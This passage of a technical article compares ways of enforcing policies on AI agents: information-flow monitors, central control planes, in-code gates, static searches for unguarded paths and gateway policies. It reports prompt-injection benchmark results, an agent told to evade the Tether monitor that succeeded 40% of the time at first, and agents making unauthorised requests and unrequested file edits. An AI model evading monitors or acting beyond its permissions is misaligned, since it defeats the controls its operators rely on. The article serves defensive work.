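The graph is more useful for rules about leaks. Suppose an agent reads a document from an outside supplier, reads a secret price list, and then tries to send an email to an outside address. A rule can block the email if its history contains both untrusted text and secret data, because each event inherits the labels of the events it depends on, through any number of steps. FORGE waits until the graph contains everything that led to the action before giving a verdict. The graph can still be incomplete if a function starts several tasks at once and FORGE has no code where those tasks send their messages.

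Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies of this kind on AgentDojo, using an agent running on GPT-4o. They ran each setup five times on 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks. In all four setups below, the program repeated the user's original request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence against planted instructions.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
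| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Plus a filter that limits the agent to selected tools | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| Plus FORGE with a broad information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Plus FORGE with rules for individual actions and arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The broad policy refuses any consequential call once the agent has untrusted text in its context. The policy with rules for individual arguments permits more work because it checks where each value came from and whether the user asked for the action. Even that policy reduced the number of completed tasks by 21 per 100, while preventing about 13 successful attacks per 100 attempts. That tradeoff would be poor for an agent that rarely reads untrusted text, and better for one that handles bank transfers all day.

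Enforcement doesn't always reduce how much work an agent completes. On τ²-Bench, where the policies were ordinary business rules, the share of successful trials rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks. The refusals probably stopped mistakes that would have made trials fail.

FORGE also enforced the order of steps in MALADE, a multi-agent system that looks for links between drugs and health problems. Agents needed a supervisor's approval before they could read drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. The average trial took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4, because blocked agents had to get approval and try again.

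The checks add little delay. With 32 agents running at once, the median check in the airline tests took 0.72 ms, measured from the agent's side. Agent Control's server took 36 ms with one control, although the two projects used different equipment and tests. Further model calls after a refusal can add much more. On AgentDojo, the average run took 7.70 seconds with the argument rules, up from 5.93 without them.

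### How Tether keeps labels on files

Tether applies the same idea to agents that run shell commands. In one example from its designers, an agent may upload a status report to an outside website but must not upload a list of the company's servers. The agent uploads the report, copies the server list into it, and uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, so a check that keeps no record of earlier commands has to treat them alike. Tether allows the first upload. When the agent copies the list, Tether transfers the label "sensitive" from the list to the report, then refuses the second upload. The label would follow the data through any number of intermediate files.

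Tether lets a policy judge a command or script by its effects. It runs the command in a temporary layer over the file system, records its requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. If the policy permits the effects, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

Sistla and colleagues replayed the sessions they had used to test Auto Mode. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 74 of the 1,590 harmless sessions (4.7%). In 50 of those, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to. In 17, it had read files marked as sensitive or secret, often through a search that opened every file on the machine. Tether cannot detect whether the agent used the contents of a file opened by such a search, so it treats every opened file as used.

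The perfect score applies only to attacks whose steps Tether can model. The researchers left out sessions with background programs or database operations, as well as attacks that depend on meaning, such as a malicious change to code that the agent may edit. By their count, 28.2% of sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make. They also refined their policy by running it on benchmark sessions, so the result is weak evidence of how Tether would handle attacks that nobody anticipated when writing the rules.

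A separate test used an agent instructed to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded 40% of the time against an early version of Tether. The researchers fixed the gaps it exposed, and by the third version the rate was zero. The test covered only ten tasks in a simple artificial environment and, again, only actions that Tether can model.

Because attacks are rare in ordinary use, even a 4.7% false-alarm rate can mean that most blocks are wrong. If one session in a thousand contains an attack, a thousand sessions produce one correct block and about 46 wrong ones. Staff who see that ratio may start approving blocked actions without reading them. Tether also slows the agent down because it records operating-system requests with strace, a Linux tool that adds considerable overhead. Its designers suggest replacing strace with a faster method such as eBPF.

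Tether would not stop the two $400 refunds, because it doesn't track what happens inside the payment provider's service. To enforce that rule, the shop needs only a running total for each order, which every agent updates before it pays.

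## Central control planes compared with checks written into each agent

A shop with one support agent can easily keep its refund limit in an if-statement. Deciding where to keep rules gets harder when many teams build agents that must follow the same ones. A company can leave the rules in each agent's code or move them to a control plane, a central service that stores, changes and logs the policies of many agents. Galileo and Microsoft make mostly the same argument for central policy.

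### The argument for keeping rules in one place

1. Developers add checks wherever they happen to need them, so a company's rules end up spread across prompts, tool functions and framework settings.
2. Separate copies of a rule drift apart, and a security team can't easily audit them.
3. To change a rule, developers have to edit, test and redeploy every agent that contains it.
4. A company should therefore keep its rules in one place, outside the agents' code.

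Sheth relies mostly on the third step. He accepts that the guardrails built into agent frameworks act at the right points in an agent's run, but objects that they sit in the source code. In a company with fifty agents, he says, one policy change becomes fifty engineering tickets. With a single edit in Agent Control, a compliance team could change how every agent detects personal data, and no developer would have to restart anything.

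Microsoft relies more on the first two. It reports that customers were combining classifiers, validation code and custom checks throughout their programs. A team that writes a rule as an OpenAI guardrail has to rewrite it for LangChain, and the security team has no single place to read both versions. General policy engines, which many companies already use to decide who may access what, don't solve this alone because they have no model of an agent's loop. Each team still has to work out when to consult the engine, what to send it and how to enforce its decision.

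Microsoft adds that ordinary access control is too narrow. For example, a token that is safe for posting a meeting summary to Slack becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

### How far the premises hold

The first two premises are plausible to anyone who has had to change a number copied into several programs. For now, though, they rest on statements from two companies with tools to promote. Neither company gives figures for how many copies of a rule a typical firm has, how often the copies differ, or what the differences cost.

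Checks that run inside each agent can still be defined in one place. Fifty agents can import the same `check_refund` function from a shared library, so an auditor has one function to read, with one set of tests and one change history.

The third premise is true of a limit that a developer has typed into the source code. A local check can instead look the limit up each time it runs:

```python
if amount > settings.get("refund_limit"):
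    raise PermissionError("refund above the limit")
```

If `settings` reads from a database, staff can change the limit without touching the program. Agent Control's README also argues that hardcoded checks can't adapt to new attack patterns. Somebody has to edit a rule on a server too, but the edit reaches the agents sooner.

Sheth also argues that gateways have no access to the tool an agent selected, the arguments it passed or the data that came back. This is true of a proxy that screens only the user's message and the final answer. But a gateway in front of the tool servers receives all three, and the gateways in the guardscope tests checked tool calls.

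The premises support having one authoritative copy of each rule, but they don't establish a need for one server that evaluates every call. Microsoft's own design doesn't require such a server, because each host program loads the manifest as a file and the policy engine runs beside the agent. The security team writes the rule once, but the company still has to deliver the new file to fifty hosts. That could mean an automatic download or fifty deployments, depending on how the company ships its files.

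### One changed rule in fifty agents

Suppose the shop belongs to a group that runs fifty agents, each with its own program and its own way of paying refunds. The group lowers its refund limit from $500 to $300. The work depends on where the limit is:

| | In each agent's code | In a shared library | On a central server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to the rule | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Deployments of agents | 50 | 50 | 0 |
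| Where the $500 limit can survive | Any of the 50 programs | Any program that still uses the old version of the library | Stored copies, duplicated controls and agents that nobody attached to the control |

The shared library saves 49 edits but no deployments, because each team still has to release its agent with the new version.

Fifty deployments also take much longer than one. Assume that a team needs five days on average, that the teams work independently, and that an unfinished ticket is equally likely to be finished on any given day. Half the agents then have the new limit after about three and a half days. The average wait for the last of n agents is

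5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) days,

which for fifty agents is about 22 days. For most of that time, a customer's refund depends on which agent answers. The five days are invented, but the sum in brackets is about 4.5 for any average, so the slowest team always takes several times as long as a typical one.

On the central server, the change takes effect within a minute unless an agent fails to refresh its stored copy. The old limit can also survive in other ways. An administrator may have duplicated the control to adjust it for one agent, and editing the original doesn't change the duplicate. Developers may also have left their old if-statements in place when they moved to the server. With a limit of $300, a leftover check at $500 does no harm, because the server refuses the refund first. If the limit is later raised to $700, the leftover check still refuses a $600 refund, and the policy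 team will find nothing in its rules to explain why.

Before the first central change, developers have to add the startup call and the hooks to all fifty programs and deploy them, work that the zero in the last column does not include. By this count, moving existing agents to the server takes about as much work as changing one rule the old way, so it saves work from the second change onwards. For a new agent, the difference in work is small, since its developer has to write either a check or a decorator.

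The figure of zero also holds only if the hooks already send everything the new rule needs. Suppose the group lets members of its loyalty scheme keep the $500 limit. The wrapper around `issue_refund` sends an order number and an amount but no membership status. Either developers change fifty programs to send it, or somebody writes an evaluator that looks up the membership from the server. Microsoft's snapshots have the same limitation.

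Fifty agents may describe refunds differently. If one records amounts in cents, it sends 600 for a six-dollar refund, and a central limit of 300 dollars blocks it. The group would have to agree on a common format for refund requests before one rule could work for all the agents, which would mean more work in each agent's code.

### Hooks remain in the developers' hands

Even when the rules are on a server, the hooks are still in each agent's code. Developers choose which functions to decorate, and a central rule applies only to those functions.

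Suppose developers have decorated the refund function in 49 of 50 agents. When the policy team lowers the refund limit, the dashboard shows 49 refund functions, all under the new rule. The fiftieth agent's function never contacts the server, so it doesn't appear on the dashboard and can pay out $900 regardless of the limit. The team would notice the gap only if they already knew there should be 50 functions.

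Local checks aren't inherently better, since a developer can forget an if-statement as easily as a decorator. But a team that updates fifty agents by hand has to open each program and may notice a missing check, while a team that changes one central rule has no reason to open any of them. A central dashboard can therefore make people more confident without covering more functions.

Splunk advertises that its product can guard actions in real time across "100% of traffic". Only the vendor makes this claim, and at best it can apply to the traffic that reaches the product. In the example, 49 out of 49 reporting functions also counts as 100%, because the figure leaves out any function that doesn't report.

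The promise of "no code changes" also needs qualification. It holds for later changes to the rules, but developers must first add hooks to the agent's code. Agent Control's overview on Splunk's site says that the product blocks harmful content and data leaks without requiring changes to an agent's code. Splunk's setup guide, however, tells developers to add a logger and a call to `init`, and to wrap each model and tool call in the decorator. The project's README describes "Safety Without Code Changes" as something a developer gets by adding `@control()`.

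The gap also has no obvious owner, since policy teams and developers can both do their jobs as described while a payment function stays undecorated. TechTarget's *Cisco Galileo buy reflects blurring lines in AI observability* found similar confusion over who monitors agents in general. Varun Raj, who heads platform teams at a consulting firm, told the magazine that platform, security and governance staff all take part, but no single team is responsible for the whole.

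Audits have the same limitation. If a customer disputes a refund from May, an auditor needs to know which refund limit applied that day and whether the agent's call was checked. With local checks, the source history holds the limit, but the auditor has to find the right repository and establish which version was running. A control plane can make this much easier. Splunk's setup records each control's run in the same log as the agent's own steps, and Agent Control provides comprehensive audit trails, according to its README. None of the published evaluations of agent controls discussed here independently tests those trails, and an undecorated function would have no entry to test.

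### AgentSpec and rules outside the code

A company can separate its rules from its agents' code without running a policy server. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for such rules. The shop's limit, with a person asked to approve larger refunds, might look like this:

```text
rule @large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check
  amount_above(500)
enforce
  user_inspection
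end
```

The `trigger` line names the event that activates the rule. The `check` section lists conditions, all of which must be true, and the `enforce` section specifies the response. Besides asking a person, AgentSpec can stop the agent, run a substitute action or have the model reconsider. Each condition is a Python function that returns true or false, so somebody would still have to write `amount_above`. Once it exists, changing 500 to 300 means editing only the rule.

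AgentSpec attaches to the LangChain function that runs each step of an agent's loop. It can act before a tool runs, after the tool returns, and when the agent finishes. Its coverage therefore has the same limits as the Strands plugin's. Wang and colleagues describe no service for distributing rules, so a group with fifty agents would have to deliver the rule file to each one.

The researchers tested hand-written rules on an agent that writes and runs Python, using 25 kinds of risky instruction with 30 examples of each. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. In 58 of the 89 unflagged programs, the agent had not written the flaw that the instruction asked for. Excluding those 58 programs raises the figure to 91%, which seems to be the basis for the researchers' claim of more than 90%. They inspected the flagged programs, judged about one in six harmless,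 and let those run.

For an agent that controls a household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, such as pouring water onto a laptop, in ten categories. The share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so these results show what rules can do against dangers known in advance.

Evaluating the conditions took 2.8 milliseconds on average for the programming agent and 1.1 for the robot. These times aren't directly comparable with Agent Control's, but a check inside the process avoids the request to a server.

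### What a check inside the agent can read

A local check can use anything that the agent's program can read. For the shop, the amount of a refund is often less informative than the order it belongs to:

```python
def may_refund(order_id, amount):
    order = db.orders.get(order_id)
    return order.delivered and order.refunded + amount <= order.price
```

A developer can test a check written into an agent together with the rest of the program, on a copy of the database. If a colleague renames a column, the test fails before the release. With a central rule, the same kind of mistake could go live without producing an error.

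Local checks of this kind have some experimental support. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four of them, which they call gates, to an airline agent in τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark on which FORGE was also tested. A gate is a Python function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". It can read the database but not change it, and it doesn't call a language model. If a gate rejects a call, the tool doesn't run and the agent receives the reason.

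Such checks were useful because the airline's tools enforce almost none of its policy. The tool for cancelling a reservation confirms that the reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the fare rules forbid that. In 78% of the failed trials, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. The four gates refused cancellations that didn't qualify, baggage changes that broke the allowance, any change to the number of passengers, and writes to a record that the agent hadn't read first.

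Reddy and colleagues ran all 50 tasks five times with each setup, using GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model. They then repeated the experiment with 15 new runs per task:

| | Without gates | With four gates |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 250 trials | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Repetition, 750 trials | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| Tasks solved in all five trials of the first experiment | 8.0% | 26.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected at least one call, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks it rose by five percentage points, which could be chance. GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that result comes from a single run, and the gain could be close to zero.

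In one task, a simulated customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gate solved the task in all 16 trials, while those without it solved it in at most one of 16. The gate reads the reservation record in the database, so a customer's false claims can't change its decision.

Reddy and colleagues compared the calls the gates rejected with the benchmark's correct solutions. All 161 of the cancellation gate's rejections were right, but only two of the baggage gate's 42 were. The researchers attribute nearly all of the improvement to the cancellation gate, but their evidence is mixed. Removing that gate from a set of five lowered the success rate only slightly, although removing any of the others raised it.

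Correct refusals didn't always help the agent either. In one task, a gate repeatedly rejected the agent's calls, and the agent never found a permitted way to finish. Part of the overall gain may come from the reasons given with refusals, which made a large difference in the ActPlane tests. The researchers wrote the gates from the same policy that governs the test tasks, so new tasks would be a fairer test.

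Gates did not improve results in the benchmark's retail section, where the tools already refuse many forbidden calls. The agent solved 37 of 64 trials with gates and 40 without them. The difference could be chance, though a mistake in one gate did block some corrected attempts. FORGE had also helped much more with the airline tasks than with the retail ones. Reddy and colleagues conclude that a developer should either leave out redundant gates or build the rule into the tool.

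The experiment supports checks that read the application's state, which are easiest to write where that state already is. It does not compare local checks with central ones. A policy server could have refused the same cancellations if the harness had sent it the reservation record. But somebody would have had to add the code for sending it to each agent, and the airline would then be sending customer records to another service with every request.

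### One wrong rule, or one outage

A mistake in a central rule reaches every agent as quickly as a correction does. Suppose fifty agents use the same refund limit, and each edit to it has a 2% chance of being wrong. If each agent's limit is edited separately, the expected number of agents with a wrong limit is one (50 × 0.02). With one central edit, the expected number is also one, because there is a 2% chance that all fifty limits are wrong.

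If each edit has a 2% chance of containing a mistake, fifty separate edits and one central edit both produce one faulty agent on average, but the risks differ. With separate edits, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, but mistakes will rarely affect more than three or four agents. With the central edit, the chance of a mistake is only 2%, but a mistake stops or misdirects refunds in all fifty agents. A group that can tolerate one faulty agent but not fifty has reason to prefer separate edits.

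As with failed checks, people soon notice when a central rule blocks too much, and one administrator can then reverse the edit. If the rule blocks too little, fifty agents keep making payments that it should have blocked, and this continues until someone reads the logs.

In AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write rules, and one of them blocked too much. Asked to prevent dangerous pouring, the model wrote a rule that banned the robot from pouring anything, including water for a plant. Such a rule is a nuisance in a single robot but a bigger problem across 50 agents. An administrator can limit the damage by first having the rule log matches without blocking them, or by attaching it to one agent before the other 49.

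An outage also affects every agent at once. A server that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. During that time, all fifty agents either run without their checks or can't issue refunds, depending on how each control handles failure. Strands Agents' documentation advises developers to verify that the server is running when controls don't trigger, which suggests that an outage can look the same as having nothing to block.

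The server also needs upkeep. It stores its data in a Postgres database, and new versions of the server can change the database's structure. According to the package notes for Agent Control, an upgrade that fails halfway may leave the earlier changes in place, so the operator has to check the database's current state before trying again. A local check has no server to maintain. If it crashes, the failure stays within one agent, but it can still be dangerous, since Reddy and colleagues' gates allow the call when they crash.

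### Choosing a place for each rule

| | Checks in each agent | Central control plane |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Depends on fifty teams or a shared library | One rule, if all agents describe the action alike |
| Speed of change | One release per agent, unless the check looks its limits up | About a minute, if the hooks send the data it needs |
| Audit | Source history in each repository | One list of rules and one log, for functions with hooks |
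| Context | Anything the program can read | What the hook sends or the server can look up |
| Added delay | 1 to 3 ms in AgentSpec's tests | 36 ms with one control in Agent Control's laptop test |

A group of companies can enforce some rules from a central server and others in individual applications. A ban on sending passwords by email suits a central server because it means the same thing in all fifty agents, and security staff may want to extend it within minutes of an incident. Checking whether a reservation qualifies for cancellation fits better in the application, preferably in the cancellation tool itself, since the answer depends on records that one application holds and on rules that rarely change overnight.

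The group could enforce refund limits both on the server and in each agent's code. The server would hold the $300 limit for the whole group, while each agent's own function would compare the refund with what the customer paid. A refund would need to pass both checks, and a mistake that made one too lenient would not disable the other. The drawback is that the group would have a second place to look whenever a legitimate refund failed.

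### Dependence on a supplier

When Sheth launched Agent Control, he warned that larger platforms had bought three of the leading open-source guardrail projects within a year and that companies were running out of independent options. He presented an open-source control plane as the solution. Less than a month later, on 9 April 2026, Cisco announced it was buying Galileo, as SiliconANGLE's *Cisco buys Galileo to strengthen Splunk's agentic monitoring capabilities* (2026) reported.

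Cisco has since completed its purchase of Galileo, whose product is now called Splunk Agent Observability. According to IT-Online's *Cisco enhances Splunk to deliver trusted AI at scale* (2026), Cisco first announced the renamed product for customers' own data centres and by September also offered it in Splunk's cloud and in Cisco Cloud Control.

Agent Control's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, and a change of owner doesn't withdraw that permission for versions already released. Microsoft's specification uses the similarly permissive MIT licence. If Cisco lost interest in the project, the shop could keep running its copy. But the licence doesn't oblige Cisco to fix bugs, or to put new features into the free version instead of the paid one. The shop would need staff who could maintain a policy server, or another company willing to do it.

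The licence also doesn't cover everything a working installation depends on. For example, a control may depend on Galileo's Luna-2 models. Lin, in *Splunk Observability + Galileo*, recommends Luna-2 as a cheaper judge than large models. Lin also says the product can intercept harmful prompts and outputs in under 200 milliseconds, but describes no test behind that figure. A company that had to replace Luna-2 would need to test its controls again, because another model would set a different boundary between acceptable and harmful text.

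Splunk's version also ties the agents' code to its own product. In the setup guide, each program gets the ID for its controls from a Splunk logger. If the group moved from Splunk to the open-source server, it could keep the `@control()` lines but would have to change the startup code in all fifty agents. That would mean another fifty deployments, unless the developers had put that code in a shared library.

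Local checks create a different kind of dependence, because a framework's own guardrails tie a team to that framework. A plain Python function like `may_refund` is easier to move to another framework because it needs only the shop's database.

Large customers may worry less about the licence than about what Cisco does with the product. Steve Koelpin, who oversees AI monitoring at one of the fifty largest American companies, told TechTarget that what matters is whether Cisco makes Galileo a natural part of Splunk or leaves it as another dashboard that nobody wants to manage.

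## How to find unprotected paths and close them

An unprotected path produces no error, so a developer has to look for it. The best place to start is with the functions that act directly on the resource. However many tools an agent has, only a few functions can move money or change a database, and any tool that does either has to use one of them.

### An inventory and a search

For the shop, the inventory could look like this:

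| What the agent could damage | Functions that can change it |
|---|---|
| Payment account | `payments.refund` |
| Customer records | `db.increase`, `db.update` |
| Customers' inboxes | The mail library's sending function |
| Anything else the machine can reach | `asyncio.create_subprocess_shell` |

The last row covers the shell tool, because a shell command can start a program that uses any of the others. The developer should also list every password and token the agent's process can read, and what each one permits. PocketOS's founder didn't know that his token for managing web domains could delete live data.

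A static check, meaning a program that examines source code without running it, can then follow the calls from each tool. In outline:

```python
def find_gaps(function, path=()):
    if function in path or function in wrapped:
        return
    path += (function,)
    if function in has_effect:
        report(path)
    for callee in calls[function]:
        find_gaps(callee, path)

for tool in TOOLS.values():
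    find_gaps(tool)
```

The search stops following a path when it reaches a wrapper, and reports every path that reaches a real effect without passing through one. It would report `update_customer`, which calls `db.update`. It would also report `issue_refund` if the harness's table held the original function instead of its wrapper.

The search would not report a decorated `close_complaint`, even though its wrapper doesn't send the server an amount. To catch this, the developer has to record which check each effect needs, so that only the wrapper around `issue_refund` ends the search for a route to `payments.refund`. The list of calls is also hard to complete in Python, because a program can pick a function by name at runtime. The search can't follow a shell command into `settle_complaints.py`, so the inventory counts starting a program as an effect in itself.

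### How researchers searched the Linux kernel

Linux Security Modules (LSM) is a framework that lets administrators add their own access rules to the Linux kernel. Its developers placed hooks by hand throughout the kernel's source code. Each hook calls the administrator's module to check whether an operation is allowed. Like a developer who adds decorators to an agent, they had to ask whether they had missed a place.

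Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, turned the question into one about types. CQUAL is a tool that lets programmers attach extra labels to the types in a C program. The method has four steps:

1. Every variable that refers to a protected object, such as an open file, starts with the label `unchecked`.
2. Every function that reads or changes such an object demands the label `checked`.
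3. A hook changes the label from `unchecked` to `checked`.
4. CQUAL follows each object from function to function and reports an error wherever an unchecked one could reach a function that demands a checked one.

The kernel has far too many such places to label by hand, so the researchers modified a compiler and wrote scripts to label them. They distinguished complete mediation, where some hook runs before each operation, from complete authorization, where the right hooks run. For complete authorization, each kind of permission gets its own label, so removing a file from a directory, for example, takes three labels.

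They searched four parts of Linux 2.4.9 for missing hooks and got 524 errors, 431 of them in the networking code. About three quarters disappeared once they marked certain functions as safe, such as those that only set up an object or count how many programs are using it. They examined the remaining 126 and were surprised to find only a couple that anyone could exploit.

In one of these, the kernel's file-locking code looked up a file by its number, checked permission, and then looked up the number again before locking the file. Between the two lookups, another part of the same program could make the number refer to a different file. The researchers posted a fix, which later kernels included. A tool function that checks one copy of a record and then fetches the record again has the same weakness.

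The whole process took around 40 minutes on a 667 MHz computer. Most agents are much smaller programs than the kernel, so most of a developer's work would be reading false alarms. The search skipped global variables, which made up less than 2% of the protected objects, and it could miss an object that the code had taken out of a larger structure.

A Python developer can borrow the idea with ordinary type annotations:

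```python
CheckedRefund = NewType("CheckedRefund", Refund)

def check_refund(refund: Refund) -> CheckedRefund: ...
def pay(refund: CheckedRefund) -> None: ...
```

A type checker such as mypy then reports any code that passes a plain `Refund` to `pay`. Python ignores these labels when the program runs, and a colleague could write `CheckedRefund(refund)` without running the check. But a reviewer can look for such cases by searching the code for `CheckedRefund`.

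### Comparing approvals with what happened

Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) also looked for missing hooks in a running kernel. In *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, they recorded each operation on a protected object and the permission checks that had run. They assumed that the developers had placed most hooks correctly, so they treated an operation with fewer checks than similar ones as suspicious.

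This exposed `setgroups16`, an old version of the call that changes which groups a process belongs to. The kernel kept it for compatibility, but it lacked the hook that the current version had. They also found a field that a program needed an extra permission to set directly, but could clear without that permission by giving up a claim on a file. The shop has a similar pair in `add_store_credit` and `update_customer`, which write to the same column.

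Recording only one system call in 20 slowed a benchmark by slightly more than 10%. More importantly, a log covers only code that has run, and one of the benchmarks ran about 20% of the kernel's code. A log would also have missed the file-locking flaw, which appears only if a program swaps the files at the right moment. The static search found that flaw without running any code, so the two methods complement each other.

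The shop can make this comparison every night, using the payment provider's list of refunds as the independent record. Every refund on the list should match an approval in the control's log:

```sql
SELECT r.id, r.order_id, r.amount
FROM provider_refunds AS r
LEFT JOIN decisions AS d
  ON d.call_id = r.call_id AND d.verdict = 'allow'
WHERE d.call_id IS NULL;
```

Any row in the result is a refund that nobody approved. A similar query for refunds with the verdict `deny` would show those that went through despite being denied. The provider's list is better for this than the kernel records used in guardscope because it includes the amounts.

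Both records must include the same identifier for each call. In guardscope, the identifier is sent with the request and the control copies it into its log, which lets Toyoda and colleagues detect invented identifiers. The shop's staff and the agent should also use different payment credentials, or every refund the staff make by hand will look like a gap.

The comparison covers any route to the payment account, including ones the developer never thought of, but it finds them only after the money has gone. If the query runs once a day, the average delay is 12 hours. The comparison also needs a record that the agent can't edit, and many systems don't keep a record when a program only reads data.

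### A refund that the policy must refuse

A developer can borrow guardscope's preliminary test, a call that the policy must deny, and make it a condition for starting the agent:

```python
async def refund_check_works():
    try:
        await harness.run_tool(
            "issue_refund", {"order_id": "TEST", "amount": 900})
    except ControlViolationError as error:
        return error.control_name == "refund-limit"
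    return False
```

The attribute `control_name` is a placeholder for wherever the installed version stores the matching control's name. If the function returns false or any other error occurs, the agent doesn't start. The program should also wait until the refusal appears in the server's log, because the nightly comparison would be unreliable if the check worked but the logging didn't.

The call goes through the harness, so this one test catches several mistakes from earlier examples. It fails if the harness stored the function without its wrapper, somebody renamed the tool, the developer supplied the wrong ID for the agent's controls, or an administrator switched the refund control off. When the check is broken, the test refund really runs, so the test must use either an order number that the payment provider will reject or the provider's test account.

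Each test covers one control on one tool at one moment. If an administrator switches off the control an hour later, the agent keeps running without it, so the program should repeat the test at intervals. The tests also miss any tool that nobody thought to test.

### Making protection the default

A registry can make it impossible to forget a decorator on a tool. Suppose the shop's wrapper sets a mark called `is_controlled` on each function it returns:

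```python
def register(func):
    if not getattr(func, "is_controlled", False):
        raise TypeError(f"{func.__name__} has no control")
    TOOLS[func.__name__] = func
    return func
```

The program now won't start if a tool has no wrapper or if the two decorators are in the wrong order. Alternatively, `register` could apply the wrapper itself, so developers couldn't forget it. A developer who wants an unchecked tool, such as one that formats dates, would have to mark it with a separate decorator, and an auditor could list all the exceptions with one search. At a company with 600 functions to protect, oversights would then cause unnecessary checks or error messages instead of leaving six functions unprotected without warning.

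A plugin that responds to every tool event, like the one for Strands, gives the same protection without a registry. Both approaches miss payments made inside a tool and still need a matching rule on the server. Checking every tool also adds a request to the policy server for each harmless call.

The web framework Django made a similar change. For years, developers protected each page by putting the `login_required` decorator on the function that produces it, and any page without the decorator was public. Version 5.1 (Django, 2024) added `LoginRequiredMiddleware`, which checks every request and redirects logged-out visitors to the login page. Developers who use it mark public pages with `login_not_required`.

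Developers still have to turn on the middleware by adding one line to the site's settings. The day before the release, Uri (2024) reported in *Django 5.1* that pages were still open in a test version, and another developer asked whether he had added that line. Leaving it out can expose every page, but that mistake is much easier to notice than one missing decorator among hundreds.

The new default also blocked pages that had to be public. In *Guidance on `login_not_required` for third-party views*, the maintainer of an add-on library explains that the middleware broke the addresses where other services deliver automatic messages, since those services can't log in. The maintainer wasn't sure who should add the exemption. If the library's author adds it, a site may have public pages that its owner never approved, but if the owner must add it, the library may stop working for no obvious reason.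 Another user, levimoore, asked for a setting that would list exempt addresses in *Add a LOGIN_REQUIRED_URLS_EXCEPTIONS for LoginRequiredMiddleware*, but Django's developers declined. A company that makes checks the default for its agents can expect the same argument over who should exempt tools from outside suppliers.

### Keeping the credential with the check

Registries and hooks protect the agent's route to the payment provider. The shop can protect the payment account more directly by moving the payment password out of the agent's program and into a small refund service:

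```python
# Runs in the refund service, which alone has the payment password
async def refund(order_id, amount):
    async with lock(order_id):
        if amount <= 0 or already_refunded(order_id) + amount > 500:
            raise PermissionError("refund limit for this order")
        return await payments.refund(order_id, amount)
```

The agent's `issue_refund` now sends a request to this service. `close_complaint`, `settle_complaints.py` and any later code must do the same, because only the service can pay. The lock makes requests for the same order run one at a time, so two simultaneous $400 refunds can't both pass. As long as only the service has the password, the developer no longer has to find every route to the account.

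Meeting that condition takes work. Copies of the old password may survive in settings files, backups and developers' computers, so the shop has to get a new one from the provider and cancel the old one. The agent must not be able to log in to the service's machine or read its files. Staff have to change their own scripts, and if the service fails, nobody can issue refunds. The service also can't determine whether a customer deserves her $400 refund.

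A database can apply the same principle through its own permissions. In PostgreSQL, for example, an administrator can let the agent's account change only two columns:

```sql
GRANT UPDATE (address, phone) ON customers TO support_agent;
```

If the account has no broader permission, the database rejects attempts to set `credit`, whether from `update_customer` or a script. `add_store_credit` would stop working too, so the shop would have to move it into a service with its own database account.

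### Amazon's policies at a gateway

Amazon sells a ready-made version of this arrangement. AgentCore is its set of cloud services for running agents, and AgentCore Gateway is a proxy between agents and their tools. Since 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers have been able to attach rules that the gateway applies to each tool request. The rules are in Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language. The shop's could be:

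```text
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools__issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
) when { context.input.amount <= 500 };
```

The gateway refuses every tool call that no policy permits, whereas Agent Control lets a call through if no control matches. If a developer adds a second payment tool and nobody writes a policy for it, the tool doesn't work, and somebody soon notices. A policy that forbids a call also overrides any number of policies that permit it.

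A rule can still fail to match its intent. A similar refund example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but its condition is `amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. Customers can also write rules in plain English and have the service translate them into Cedar. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes automatic checks for translated rules that are too strict, too lenient or impossible to satisfy, but an error this small would be easy to miss.

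A gateway may also have policies attached without enforcing them. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* lists two modes, `ENFORCE` and `LOG_ONLY`, and recommends testing in `LOG_ONLY` before switching to `ENFORCE`. In a preview module for setting up the service from code, AWS makes `LOG_ONLY` the default. A developer who accepts the default gets a log of refusals while the $900 refunds still go through. A test call that the policy must refuse would reveal this immediately.

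The policies apply only to MCP tools. According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the gateway always lets through MCP prompts and resources, which are templates and documents that a tool server offers. If the shop offered customer records as MCP resources, no Cedar rule would stop the agent from reading them.

AWS describes the gateway as a single checkpoint that the model can't bypass. For the shop, this is true only if the refund tool behind the gateway has the payment password and the agent doesn't. Otherwise a script can still pay refunds directly.

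### Blocking the routes that remain

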